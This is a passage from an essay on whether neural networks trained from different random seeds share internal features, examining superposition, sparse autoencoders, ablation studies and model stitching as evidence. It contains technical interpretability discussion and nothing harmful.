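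Later work has found much larger differences on a stricter test. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that were almost identical in accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They used a program that tries to prove that no change to a picture's pixels below a set size can change the label the network gives it. At one setting, the program succeeded for an average of 54.3% of the test pictures, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Networks that did well on half of the pictures also did well on the other half, so the differences were not due to the choice of test pictures. Some of the variation may reflect how easy each network is to analyze, because the program had only five minutes per picture and a failed proof doesn't show that a harmful change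 exists.

Medical researchers have begun to allow for such differences. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes the variation between seeds when comparing two models statistically, so more evidence is needed to claim that one is better.

### Which capacity the argument needs

If having the same capacity means being equally accurate on ordinary photographs, then independent runs have the same capacity and premise (1) is true. But this makes premise (3), that a part carrying the knowledge would recur wherever the capacity does, hard to believe. A network that recognizes cars by their wheels can be as accurate as one that recognizes them by their headlights, and we shouldn't expect to find a headlight detector in both.

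Two networks that differ over a few blurry pictures may still have the same ability to recognize cars. Requiring the same answer to every picture is therefore too strict a test of whether two runs have the same capacity. By that test, premise (1) is false of the typical pair of runs in all these studies.

The argument needs an intermediate level of agreement, where the two runs succeed and fail on the same sorts of cars, including cars with hidden wheels, cars in sketches and cars in showrooms, though they may disagree on scattered borderline pictures.

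Toy networks A and D, which disagreed about the car in the showroom, don't meet this standard, and neither do runs that use different cues. Such runs have different capacities as well as different realizations.

It is closer to the truth to say that the runs share the common cues and differ in the rare ones, which makes premise (1) roughly true for typical cars and doubtful for unusual ones. But if the runs recognize typical cars by the same cues, we also have reason to expect corresponding features inside them, which counts against premise (2). The most direct test of premise (1) for cars would be to hide the wheels, headlights and windows in turn and compare the runs' answers, which none of these studies did.

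## Whether the mismatch of units hides shared features

If networks from two training runs recognize typical cars by the same cues, both should have features for those cues. Yet most units in the deeper layers of Li and colleagues' AlexNets had no close match in another run. This could happen if the networks have the same features but combine them differently in their units. Premise (2) of the argument from different realizations, that no component of one run corresponds to a component of the other, would then be true of units but false of features.

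### More features than units

A layer with m units can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. A layer in superposition represents more than m features, so some of their directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference.

Interference does little harm if the features are rare. Suppose a unit with no activation function has a value h of 1 for a picture with a wheel, −1 for a picture with a bird's beak, and 0 for a picture with neither. The next layer can recover both features from h, because ReLU(h) is positive only for wheels and ReLU(−h) only for beaks. This fails when both appear in the same picture and cancel out, which happens once in 10,000 pictures if each appears independently in 1% of them. Without the ReLU, a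 weighted sum can explain at most half of the variance of either feature.

A unit can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Both units in toy network B respond to wheels and windows, but B has only two features, and their directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and whether a single decoder can still recover each feature.

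*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows that units can also become mixed when a layer has enough units for each feature to have its own. At the start of training, each feature by chance affects one unit slightly more than the others. If training favors sparse activity, that unit gradually becomes the only one that represents the feature. Two features that start with the same strongest unit may end up sharing it permanently. With n features and m units, a pair starts on the same unit with probability 1/m, and there are about n²/2 pairs. The two features can share the unit without conflict only if they push it in opposite directions, which happens half the time, so the expected number of mixed units is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations roughly agreed with this formula, but they assumed that no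 two features appear together, so the numbers don't apply to real classifiers.

The mechanism still matters for comparing runs, because under it the random seed determines which features share a unit. One run might combine cat faces with the fronts of cars, as InceptionV1 does, while another combines cat faces with something else.

### How different mixtures lower the scores

Two more toy networks, E and F, both represent wheels, windows, beaks and leaves with only two units.

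- E's units are wheel − beak and window − leaf.
- F's units are wheel − leaf and window − beak.

Each unit of E shares one feature with each unit of F. If the features are independent and equally rare, all four correlations between their units are 0.5. ReLUs can recover the four features from either network (except when two features that share a unit occur together), so the networks contain the same information. Their units still score as quite different on all the usual measures.

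| Measure | E's units compared with F's | Recovered features compared |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Procrustes | 0.5 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 1 |

Longon, Klindt and Khosla derive the general rule for one-to-one matching in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Suppose that the features f₁, f₂, … are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A unit in one run is the sum Σ a_k f_k, and a unit in the other is Σ b_k f_k, with weights scaled so that each unit also has variance 1. When we multiply the two sums and average over pictures, the products of different features average to zero, which leaves

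correlation = Σ a_k b_k

A pure unit and an equal mix of n features again have a correlation of 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features. If both units mix n features equally and share s of them, their correlation is s/n.

If the other run's units are pure, mixing has to be extensive to push correlations down to Li and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5. But when both runs have mixed units, the correlation is already down to 0.5 if two units have two features each and share only one. With three features each and one shared, it drops to 0.33. Fairly modest mixing could therefore leave most of an AlexNet layer without partners.

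Longon and colleagues also proved that undoing the mixtures restores a perfect score if few features are present at once, the mixtures keep different combinations of features distinguishable, and the recovery method is exact. The proof assumes that both runs have the same features, so it shows that mixing can hide shared features but not that real runs share them.

### Geometry doesn't escape the problem

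Measures that ignore rotation don't correct for the mixing, though those who think runs share a geometry might hope they would. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows why. A wheel and a beak produce opposite activity in E but activity at right angles in F, and no rotation can turn one arrangement into the other.

For uncorrelated features, Liu and colleagues found that CKA and representational similarity analysis both approach the same value:

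score ≈ Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²))

Here G_a is the table of dot products between the first network's feature directions, G_b is the same table for the second network, and Tr sums a table's diagonal. The features no longer appear in the formula, so the score depends only on how each network packs them. If two networks pack the same n features into m units in unrelated random ways, and m is much smaller than n, the expected score is about m/n.

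This score can be very low even when the layers lose no information. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a layer needs on the order of k ln(n/k) units to store n features of which k are present at a time. For 1,000 features with 8 present, that is about 39 units, up to a constant factor. Two such layers with identical features would score only about 0.04.

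The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all their features were more compressed.

Real training runs probably don't pack their features in unrelated ways, since they share a design and training images. Kapoor and colleagues' rotation-invariant scores stayed above 0.5 in deep layers, which would be surprising if hundreds of units held many thousands of features arranged independently in each run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that shared training could make the packing similar, and that their theory leaves out the correlations between real features. Superposition is therefore a reason to distrust low scores, but we can't work out from it how much to raise them.

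### How a sparse autoencoder works

To compare features directly, researchers have to separate them first. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train on the activity of one layer while leaving the original network unchanged. The SAE has more hidden units than the layer does, but it can use only a few of them for each picture. In a common version, the TopK SAE, it computes

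z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector x is the layer's activity for one picture. The encoder weights W_enc and constants b_enc turn it into a longer vector, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec and b_dec, then computes x̂, an approximation of x, from the entries that remain. Training adjusts all the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. An older version uses a ReLU and a penalty on total activity in place of TopK.

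Each entry of z has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the layer's activity. Researchers treat this direction as a feature and the entry of z as the feature's strength in the picture. The SAE can use only k directions for each picture, so it does best with directions that explain a lot when they are active. An SAE trained on E could give wheels, beaks, windows and leaves one direction each, and so could an SAE trained on F. The directions for beaks would differ, but the two beak features would respond to the same pictures, so they would match perfectly.

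### SAE features from different training runs

Longon and colleagues first tried this on small networks whose features they knew. They generated 64 features, each present 10% of the time and some more important than others, and trained pairs of networks, differing only in random seed, to reproduce them using 8, 16 or 32 units. Both networks in a pair learned many of the same features, but the mixture of features in nearly every unit of one correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other.

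Replacing units with SAE features raised the soft-matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 units, and lowered it for those with 8. Longon and colleagues suspect that the smallest networks had too few features in common. With 32 units, both networks represented almost all 64 features, so a perfect method would have scored 1, and the SAEs scored slightly less.

They then trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet from different seeds, and compared them on 50,000 new pictures. In the ResNet50s, SAE features matched worse than units did in a middle layer (layer2.3) but better in a deep one (layer4.2). In the transformers, SAE features matched better in both layers tested, and the gain was larger in layer 11 than in layer 5. This is roughly what superposition predicts, because deeper layers represent more complex features that appear in fewer pictures.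 In the middle layer of the ResNet50s, the features may already have been well separated, in which case the SAE would only have added errors.

An SAE might raise the score just by making activity sparser and spreading it over more dimensions. As a control, Longon and colleagues passed one network's activity through an SAE with random weights and matched the result to the other network's trained SAE features. This test is not very demanding, because two trained SAEs might match better than a trained one and a random one regardless of what they had learned. SAEs trained on two networks with random weights would make a stronger control. This matters because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

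Linear regression gave a more mixed result. One network's SAE features generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. But predicting SAE features from SAE features worked less well than predicting units from units, except in the 32-unit toy networks. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs. The same errors affect one-to-one matching, but SAE features can still raise its scores because those scores are so low when the two networks' units mix features differently.

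### The tool has a random seed too

An SAE is itself a network that starts from random weights. When researchers compare SAE features from two training runs, they usually change both the vision network's seed and the SAE's seed, so a feature may lack a match because the vision networks differ or because the SAEs do.

Researchers did not always regard this as a serious problem. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described its SAE training as robust to the seed, after comparing two seeds at several layers of a language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, then compared individual features. They trained SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAE's seed. Two features counted as shared if the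 matching paired them by both their encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Directions at right angles have a cosine of 0.)

Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so being interpretable doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another SAE. Older SAEs with a ReLU and an activity penalty shared a larger proportion of their features, which helps explain the earlier optimism. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a layer's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

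Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs from four seeds on each of several vision models and calculated the average cosine similarity between matched directions. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the average was 0.54. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.58 with its closest match in another.

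All of this variation occurs within a single network. If a rabbit feature can disappear when only the SAE's seed changes, failing to find it in a second training run is very weak evidence that the second network lacks it.

### Making SAEs more stable

Fel and colleagues address this by restricting the directions an SAE can learn. They group the layer's activity for real pictures into 32,000 clusters and require every feature direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centers, plus a small correction. This keeps the directions of the resulting "archetypal SAE" close to the data. On DINOv2, its stability was 0.93, and it explained 89.3% of the variance in the activity, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE.

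Some of this stability may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each direction starts as one of the cluster centers, so SAEs that use the same centers start with the same directions. A stable method also isn't necessarily accurate, since it could return the same arbitrary directions every time.

Two further tests give better reasons to trust the method. In one, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether a single SAE feature tracked each kind of object. For ResNet50, the archetypal SAE was right 96% of the time and the TopK SAE 82%. In the other, they compared the SAE's directions with those the classifier uses to compute label scores. The average similarity between a label's direction and the closest SAE direction was 0.31 for the largest TopK SAE on ResNet50 and 0.62 for the best archetypal one. Even in the better SAE, a car feature's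 direction may therefore differ noticeably from the one that produces the car score.

A different approach is to train one SAE on several networks. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this with three networks: DINOv2, SigLIP (which was trained on pictures with captions) and a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. At each training step, the SAE encodes the activity of one randomly chosen network and is trained to reconstruct the activity of all three from that code. More than 1,000 of its 6,144 features were active about equally often in every network, and the hundred or so most important features were active in all three at once 50–80% of the time. Other features, including several that track perspective and depth, appeared only in DINOv2.

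The training method produces this matching by rewarding any feature that helps to reconstruct all three networks, so the matching doesn't show whether someone studying each network separately would have found the same features. Thasarathan and colleagues found that only 23–38% of the joint features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5 in an SAE trained on one of the networks alone. Some of the shortfall is probably ordinary variation between SAEs. Liu and colleagues also used jointly trained SAEs when they compared the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most of their comparisons, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activity better than its units did, but SAEs trained on each model separately might not have found the same features.

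### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This is better agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but these SAEs were smaller and the test for a match was easier.

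The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them still did much less harm to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones. About 8% of features were still unstable after training on ten times the usual amount of data.

These features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by simulating activity in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 crowded into a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because a crowded plane can be divided up in many equally good ways.

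In GPT-2, however, the subspace of unstable features was large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's, so knowing that a feature lies in it tells us little about the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that the simulation shows one possible cause of instability and doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

Researchers could use their control in vision too. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, yet an automatic method still produced convincing descriptions for many of them. Whether a feature reappears across SAEs is therefore a better test of it than whether we can describe it. A possible remedy is to collect features from many SAEs, keep those that recur most often, and use them to start a new SAE. After a little more training, such SAEs reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary ones.

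### Is there a correct list of features?

Comparing the features of two runs makes most sense if each run has a definite set of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which a network has such a set. Suppose the network's activity is always a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, the directions are distinct enough for the features to be recovered, and the inputs cover enough combinations of features. Then no other list describes the activity exactly with fewer features per input, and any shorter list must use at least twice as many for some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the features on the most economical list atomic.

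The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist in any real network, but the theory predicts that an SAE too small for the whole list will find the most common atomic features first, and that larger SAEs will keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn text into numerical codes. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components, the control, mostly shared none.

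This fits the instability results better than one might expect. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger SAEs, but the features that occurred most often were also the most likely to recur across SAEs. Common features could be real and recoverable while rarer ones remain ambiguous. All of this evidence comes from text, so it gives vision researchers a hypothesis to test. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) rightly call the SAE features they track in vision transformers "candidate" features.

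### What a claim about a feature can say

The ImageNet results suggest that in deep layers, where one would look for a car unit, comparing units makes two runs seem less alike than they are. It is hard to say by how much, because the SAE scores fell short of 1 even in toy networks that shared nearly all their features. A score below 1 between two ResNet50s could therefore be due to the networks, the SAEs or both.

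A better estimate would need a ceiling, which researchers could get by training two SAEs with different seeds on the same network, matching their features by how they respond to pictures, and measuring their agreement. They could then compare this ceiling with the agreement between SAEs trained on two different networks. If the agreement across networks were nearly as high as the ceiling, there would be little mismatch between the networks left to explain. Longon and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and the cosines that Fel and colleagues report can't replace it, because cosines between directions aren't meaningful across networks that share no axes.

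The same procedure would show what someone can claim about a particular car feature:

- If it recurs in most SAEs trained on one network and has close matches in other runs, premise (2) is false for that feature. We can then speak of a type of feature that networks of this kind learn, even if no unit in any of them is devoted to cars.
- If it recurs across SAEs but has no match in other runs, there is a real difference between the networks. The claim can still be true of the one network, as those who think each network has its own knowing part would say.
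- If it doesn't even recur across SAEs trained on the same network, its absence from another run tells us nothing. The most one can claim is that a subspace carries the information about cars, and only if the subspace itself recurs.

Each of these claims is about what a direction or subspace responds to. An SAE learns to reconstruct activity whether or not later layers use it, so a car feature that appears in every run could still have no effect on the car score.

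## Whether matched parts do the same causal work

Two units can respond identically to every picture and still affect the output differently, because their effects also depend on their outgoing weights. Suppose a toy network G gives the same scores as A but has two wheel units, each with half the outgoing weight of A's single one. All three wheel units have a correlation of 1 with one another, so matching by activity can't distinguish them. Ablation can, because removing A's wheel unit changes the car score from w + v to v, while removing one of G's changes it to v + w/2.

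### Removing selective units

Early ablation studies asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units in the same network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

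Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's performance on test images fell. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand networks.

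Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that accuracy on a single class can fall sharply with little change in overall accuracy. With 365 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points if the other classes are unaffected. They found units whose removal had similar effects in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points for bedrooms and 23 points for youth hostels. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most for classes of objects that have wheels as an important part.

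For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes is bound to be partly luck, but removing random directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing units did. More selective units also tended to do more damage to their worst-hit class when removed. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to overall damage, so the two studies' findings are consistent. Damage to individual classes is the relevant measure for a claim about cars.

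Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablating a unit can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit, because it tests a network that has already learned to rely on it. Ablation can also miss an important property that several units share, as in G. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, using 20 seeds for each setting.

- For a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty.
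- For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%.

Rewarding selectivity instead of penalizing it made the networks worse.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units, as A does with its car direction. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective sums. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. Networks can evidently recognize objects with very little class selectivity in their middle layers, but directions for particular classes persist near the output.

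This is good evidence that the capacity doesn't require class-selective units. But a network that has a bed unit may still use it, as Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet clearly did.

A later study found a larger role for selective units. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed units from ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from different random starts. Throughout training, removing the most selective units in the last of the network's four modules did more harm than removing random ones. In the earlier modules it did less harm, although selective units there mattered more in the first few epochs than later. Penalizing selectivity from the start of training reduced accuracy, but penalizing it from the fifth epoch onward made little difference. Selective units late in the network, where one would look for a car unit,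 therefore seem to matter across runs. But the study measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether removing similar units from two runs lowers accuracy on the same classes.

### Removing a feature and its match

Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested directly whether matched features have the same effect. Li used two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and kept each one fixed while varying only the random seed of the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

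1. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of the same network. He sampled 128 features from each and paired every one with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs. The matching made the features' directions agree as closely as possible overall.
2. He removed a feature by subtracting its contribution (its direction multiplied by its strength) from the layer's activity. He then ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the network's output, δ.
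3. He restored the feature, removed its match instead, and recorded that change, δ′.
4. He computed the output error, summing over the test images:

ε = Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²

The error ε is 0 if the two removals have identical effects and 1 if removing the match does nothing. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes. A match whose effect is the right size passes if the two effects point within about 29 degrees of each other.

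| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE's directions stayed at their random starting values, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. A lenient bound therefore does not explain the passes. The pass rate across the three settings would range from 7.5% to 61% with a bound of 0.1, and from 16% to 75% with a bound of 0.5.

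Matching directions alone can mislead because two features with the same direction can be active in different places. Li demonstrated this with altered copies of the SAEs, in which each feature kept its exact direction but received another feature's encoder weights, which determine where it is active. None of the 640 pairs of a feature and its copy passed.

He also calculated how much two features differ in what they add to the layer itself:

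layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two patterns of activity, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the directions and strengths are identical (c = r = 1), ρ must be at least 0.875 to keep the error within 0.25. If ρ is only 0.5, the error is 1, which is no better than removing nothing.

The layer error takes much less compute to calculate than the output error, and predictions based on it were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But one of the wrong predictions persisted on new images. The two features in that pair added nearly the same thing to the layer, with an error of 0.178, while the error at the output was 0.451, so later layers can evidently magnify a small difference.

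We can learn little about cars from these results, because more than nine in ten features got no name when Li tried to name them using outlines of objects in the pictures. Both features had a name in 30 of the failing pairs, and the names were the same in 29 of those. Two features can therefore appear to track the same kind of object and still have different effects, though this is a small sample.

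All the failures arose within a single network, so differences between networks can't explain them. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 88% of pairs failed. Comparisons of SAE features across training runs could use this kind of within-network figure as their ceiling.

### Stitching two networks together

Another way to test for use is model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015. It tests whether one network's later layers can work with the output of another network's earlier layers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak applied it to networks trained from different random seeds in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021).

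They froze the lower layers of one network and the upper layers of another, then trained a small map between them using the labels of the training images. The map computes each input channel of the upper layers as a weighted sum of the lower layers' output channels. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the error of the network the upper layers came from.

For each of several network designs, Bansal and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts and stitched the pair together at many layers. On CIFAR-10 the penalty was close to zero and never more than about 3 percentage points. Lower layers from an untrained network gave a high penalty, particularly when the join was deep in the network, so the map alone couldn't explain the low penalties between trained networks.

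CKA gave inconsistent results for networks trained from different seeds, sometimes close to 0. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is the better guide because the stitching map can discard whatever the upper layers don't use. Adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with another network, but a stitching map can discard those units. They concluded that the networks have essentially the same internal representations, which would strongly support the view that runs share a subspace.

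Toy network D shows why this doesn't follow. On ordinary photographs, its road and sky units have the same activity as A's, so they can feed A's outgoing weights with no penalty, even though the two networks rely on different evidence.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that the same thing happens in trained networks. They trained one network to sort plain patches of color. They then stitched its lower layers to the upper layers of a network that recognized gray handwritten digits, and trained the map between them to assign each color to a digit. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer where they tried stitching, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

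They also replaced the lower layers with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class. An ImageNet classifier assigned 96.6% of this noise to the intended classes when they fed it in before the third block, and all of it when they fed it in from the fourth block onward. The classifier's accuracy on real pictures was 76.1%. In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself and trained the map to turn every 7 into an 8, every 8 into a 9, and so on. This also worked, especially in the later layers.

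Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds in these cases because the lower layers have already separated the classes into clusters. The map then only has to move each cluster to a place that the upper layers associate with the right label. When they made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell.

This undermines Bansal and colleagues' conclusion about deep layers, where activity in any good classifier is likely to be clustered by class. It is a weaker objection to their result for early layers, because the noise clusters gave an accuracy below 5% before the first two blocks of the ImageNet classifier. Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might have raised that accuracy.

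Part of the problem is that the map learns from the labels, so it can use any transformation that leads to the right answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that this kind of training can make a layer appear more similar to another layer of the same network than to itself. It recommends training the map to reproduce the activity that the upper layers normally receive.

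Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's lower layers respond almost exactly as they do to the picture. They train the map on these artificial pictures, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and then test it on ordinary pictures. If the lower layers ignore shape, the artificial pictures can have the right colors but no recognizable digits. A second network that relies on shape will respond to them differently than it does to the originals, so the map learns the wrong targets and the stitch fails. The test reduces the false matches that Smith and colleagues found.

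Even this version compares whole layers, so it could show that two runs are insensitive to the same things, but not that a car unit in one has the same causal role as a car unit in the other.

### Several explanations of one network

Comparing what two parts do assumes that each part has a definite job in its own network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

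They first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the units and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that could carry out the steps. They tested each group by changing its activity and checking whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect fits, some for each algorithm.

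As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Every network in which the search found any circuits had more than one. The number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more logical functions at once, up to about four, so harder tasks do seem to allow fewer explanations. Image classifiers have a far harder task than XOR, but nobody has shown that this leaves only one explanation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

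Finding a set of units in a single network that is sufficient for recognizing cars therefore doesn't show that it is *the* part that knows about cars, because another set may also be sufficient. A unit's content also becomes less certain, because several descriptions may fit the same activity equally well. Toy network A already had this problem, because both the feature theory and the kind theory describe it correctly if directions count as parts.

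Some more modest claims hold however many circuits the network contains. For example, removing the bed unit from Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet lowers accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control what the network does. By that standard, we can say that the unit carries information about beds that the network uses, as long as we don't claim that no other part does.

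### Comparing the damage across runs

To find out whether matched parts do the same work in different training runs, researchers would have to remove them from each run and compare which classes suffer. The experiment could go like this:

1. Train perhaps twenty classifiers that differ only in their seeds.
2. Choose a component of one network that responds to cars, such as a unit, an SAE feature or a direction. Find its closest match in each of the other networks, using one set of pictures.
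3. Remove the component from each network in turn and record the change in the score for every label, using a different set of pictures.
4. Compare these changes between networks. Li's output error would work here, because classifiers trained on the same labels have outputs that mean the same thing. The scores might first need rescaling to the same range.

The comparison needs controls. Removing random components of the same size would show how much damage to expect from any removal of that size, and shuffling the matches would show how similar the effects of two unrelated removals can be. Researchers should also remove groups of similar units, not just single ones, because a network may have spare copies of a unit, as G does.

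If removing the matched components harmed recognition of cars, trucks and buses to a similar extent in every run, premise (2) of the argument from different realizations would be false for those components. If the components responded alike but removing them harmed recognition of different classes, their similar activity would have been misleading about their causal role. If a component had no match in any other run, yet removing it ruined its own network's recognition of cars, it would be the clearest case of a network with its own knowing part.

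No published study appears to have done this experiment. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) is close in one respect, because it measures how removing a single unit affects performance on each class in 20 small networks with different random starts. The units removed were in the first hidden layer, which had 20 units in each network. Some classes seemed to depend more heavily than others on a few units, but not in every network. The study compared the networks' overall patterns of damage without matching their units.

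Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing whether matched parts do the same causal work. They trained five AlexNets from different random starts to recognize places, then removed each unit in the last convolutional layer in turn and found the class whose recognition suffered most. Using three of the networks, they trained a simple program to predict that class from what a unit responds to. For units in the other two networks, the program picked the right class out of 365 about 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Some of its mistakes may have been near misses, since removing a unit that responds to beds harms recognition of both bedrooms and youth hostels.

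This is fairly good evidence that units with similar responses tend to do similar work, even in networks trained from different seeds. But it leaves most units unpredicted, and it concerns places, not objects. Zhou and colleagues had already trained the networks and removed the units one by one, so they could have matched the units and compared the damage pair by pair with little extra effort.
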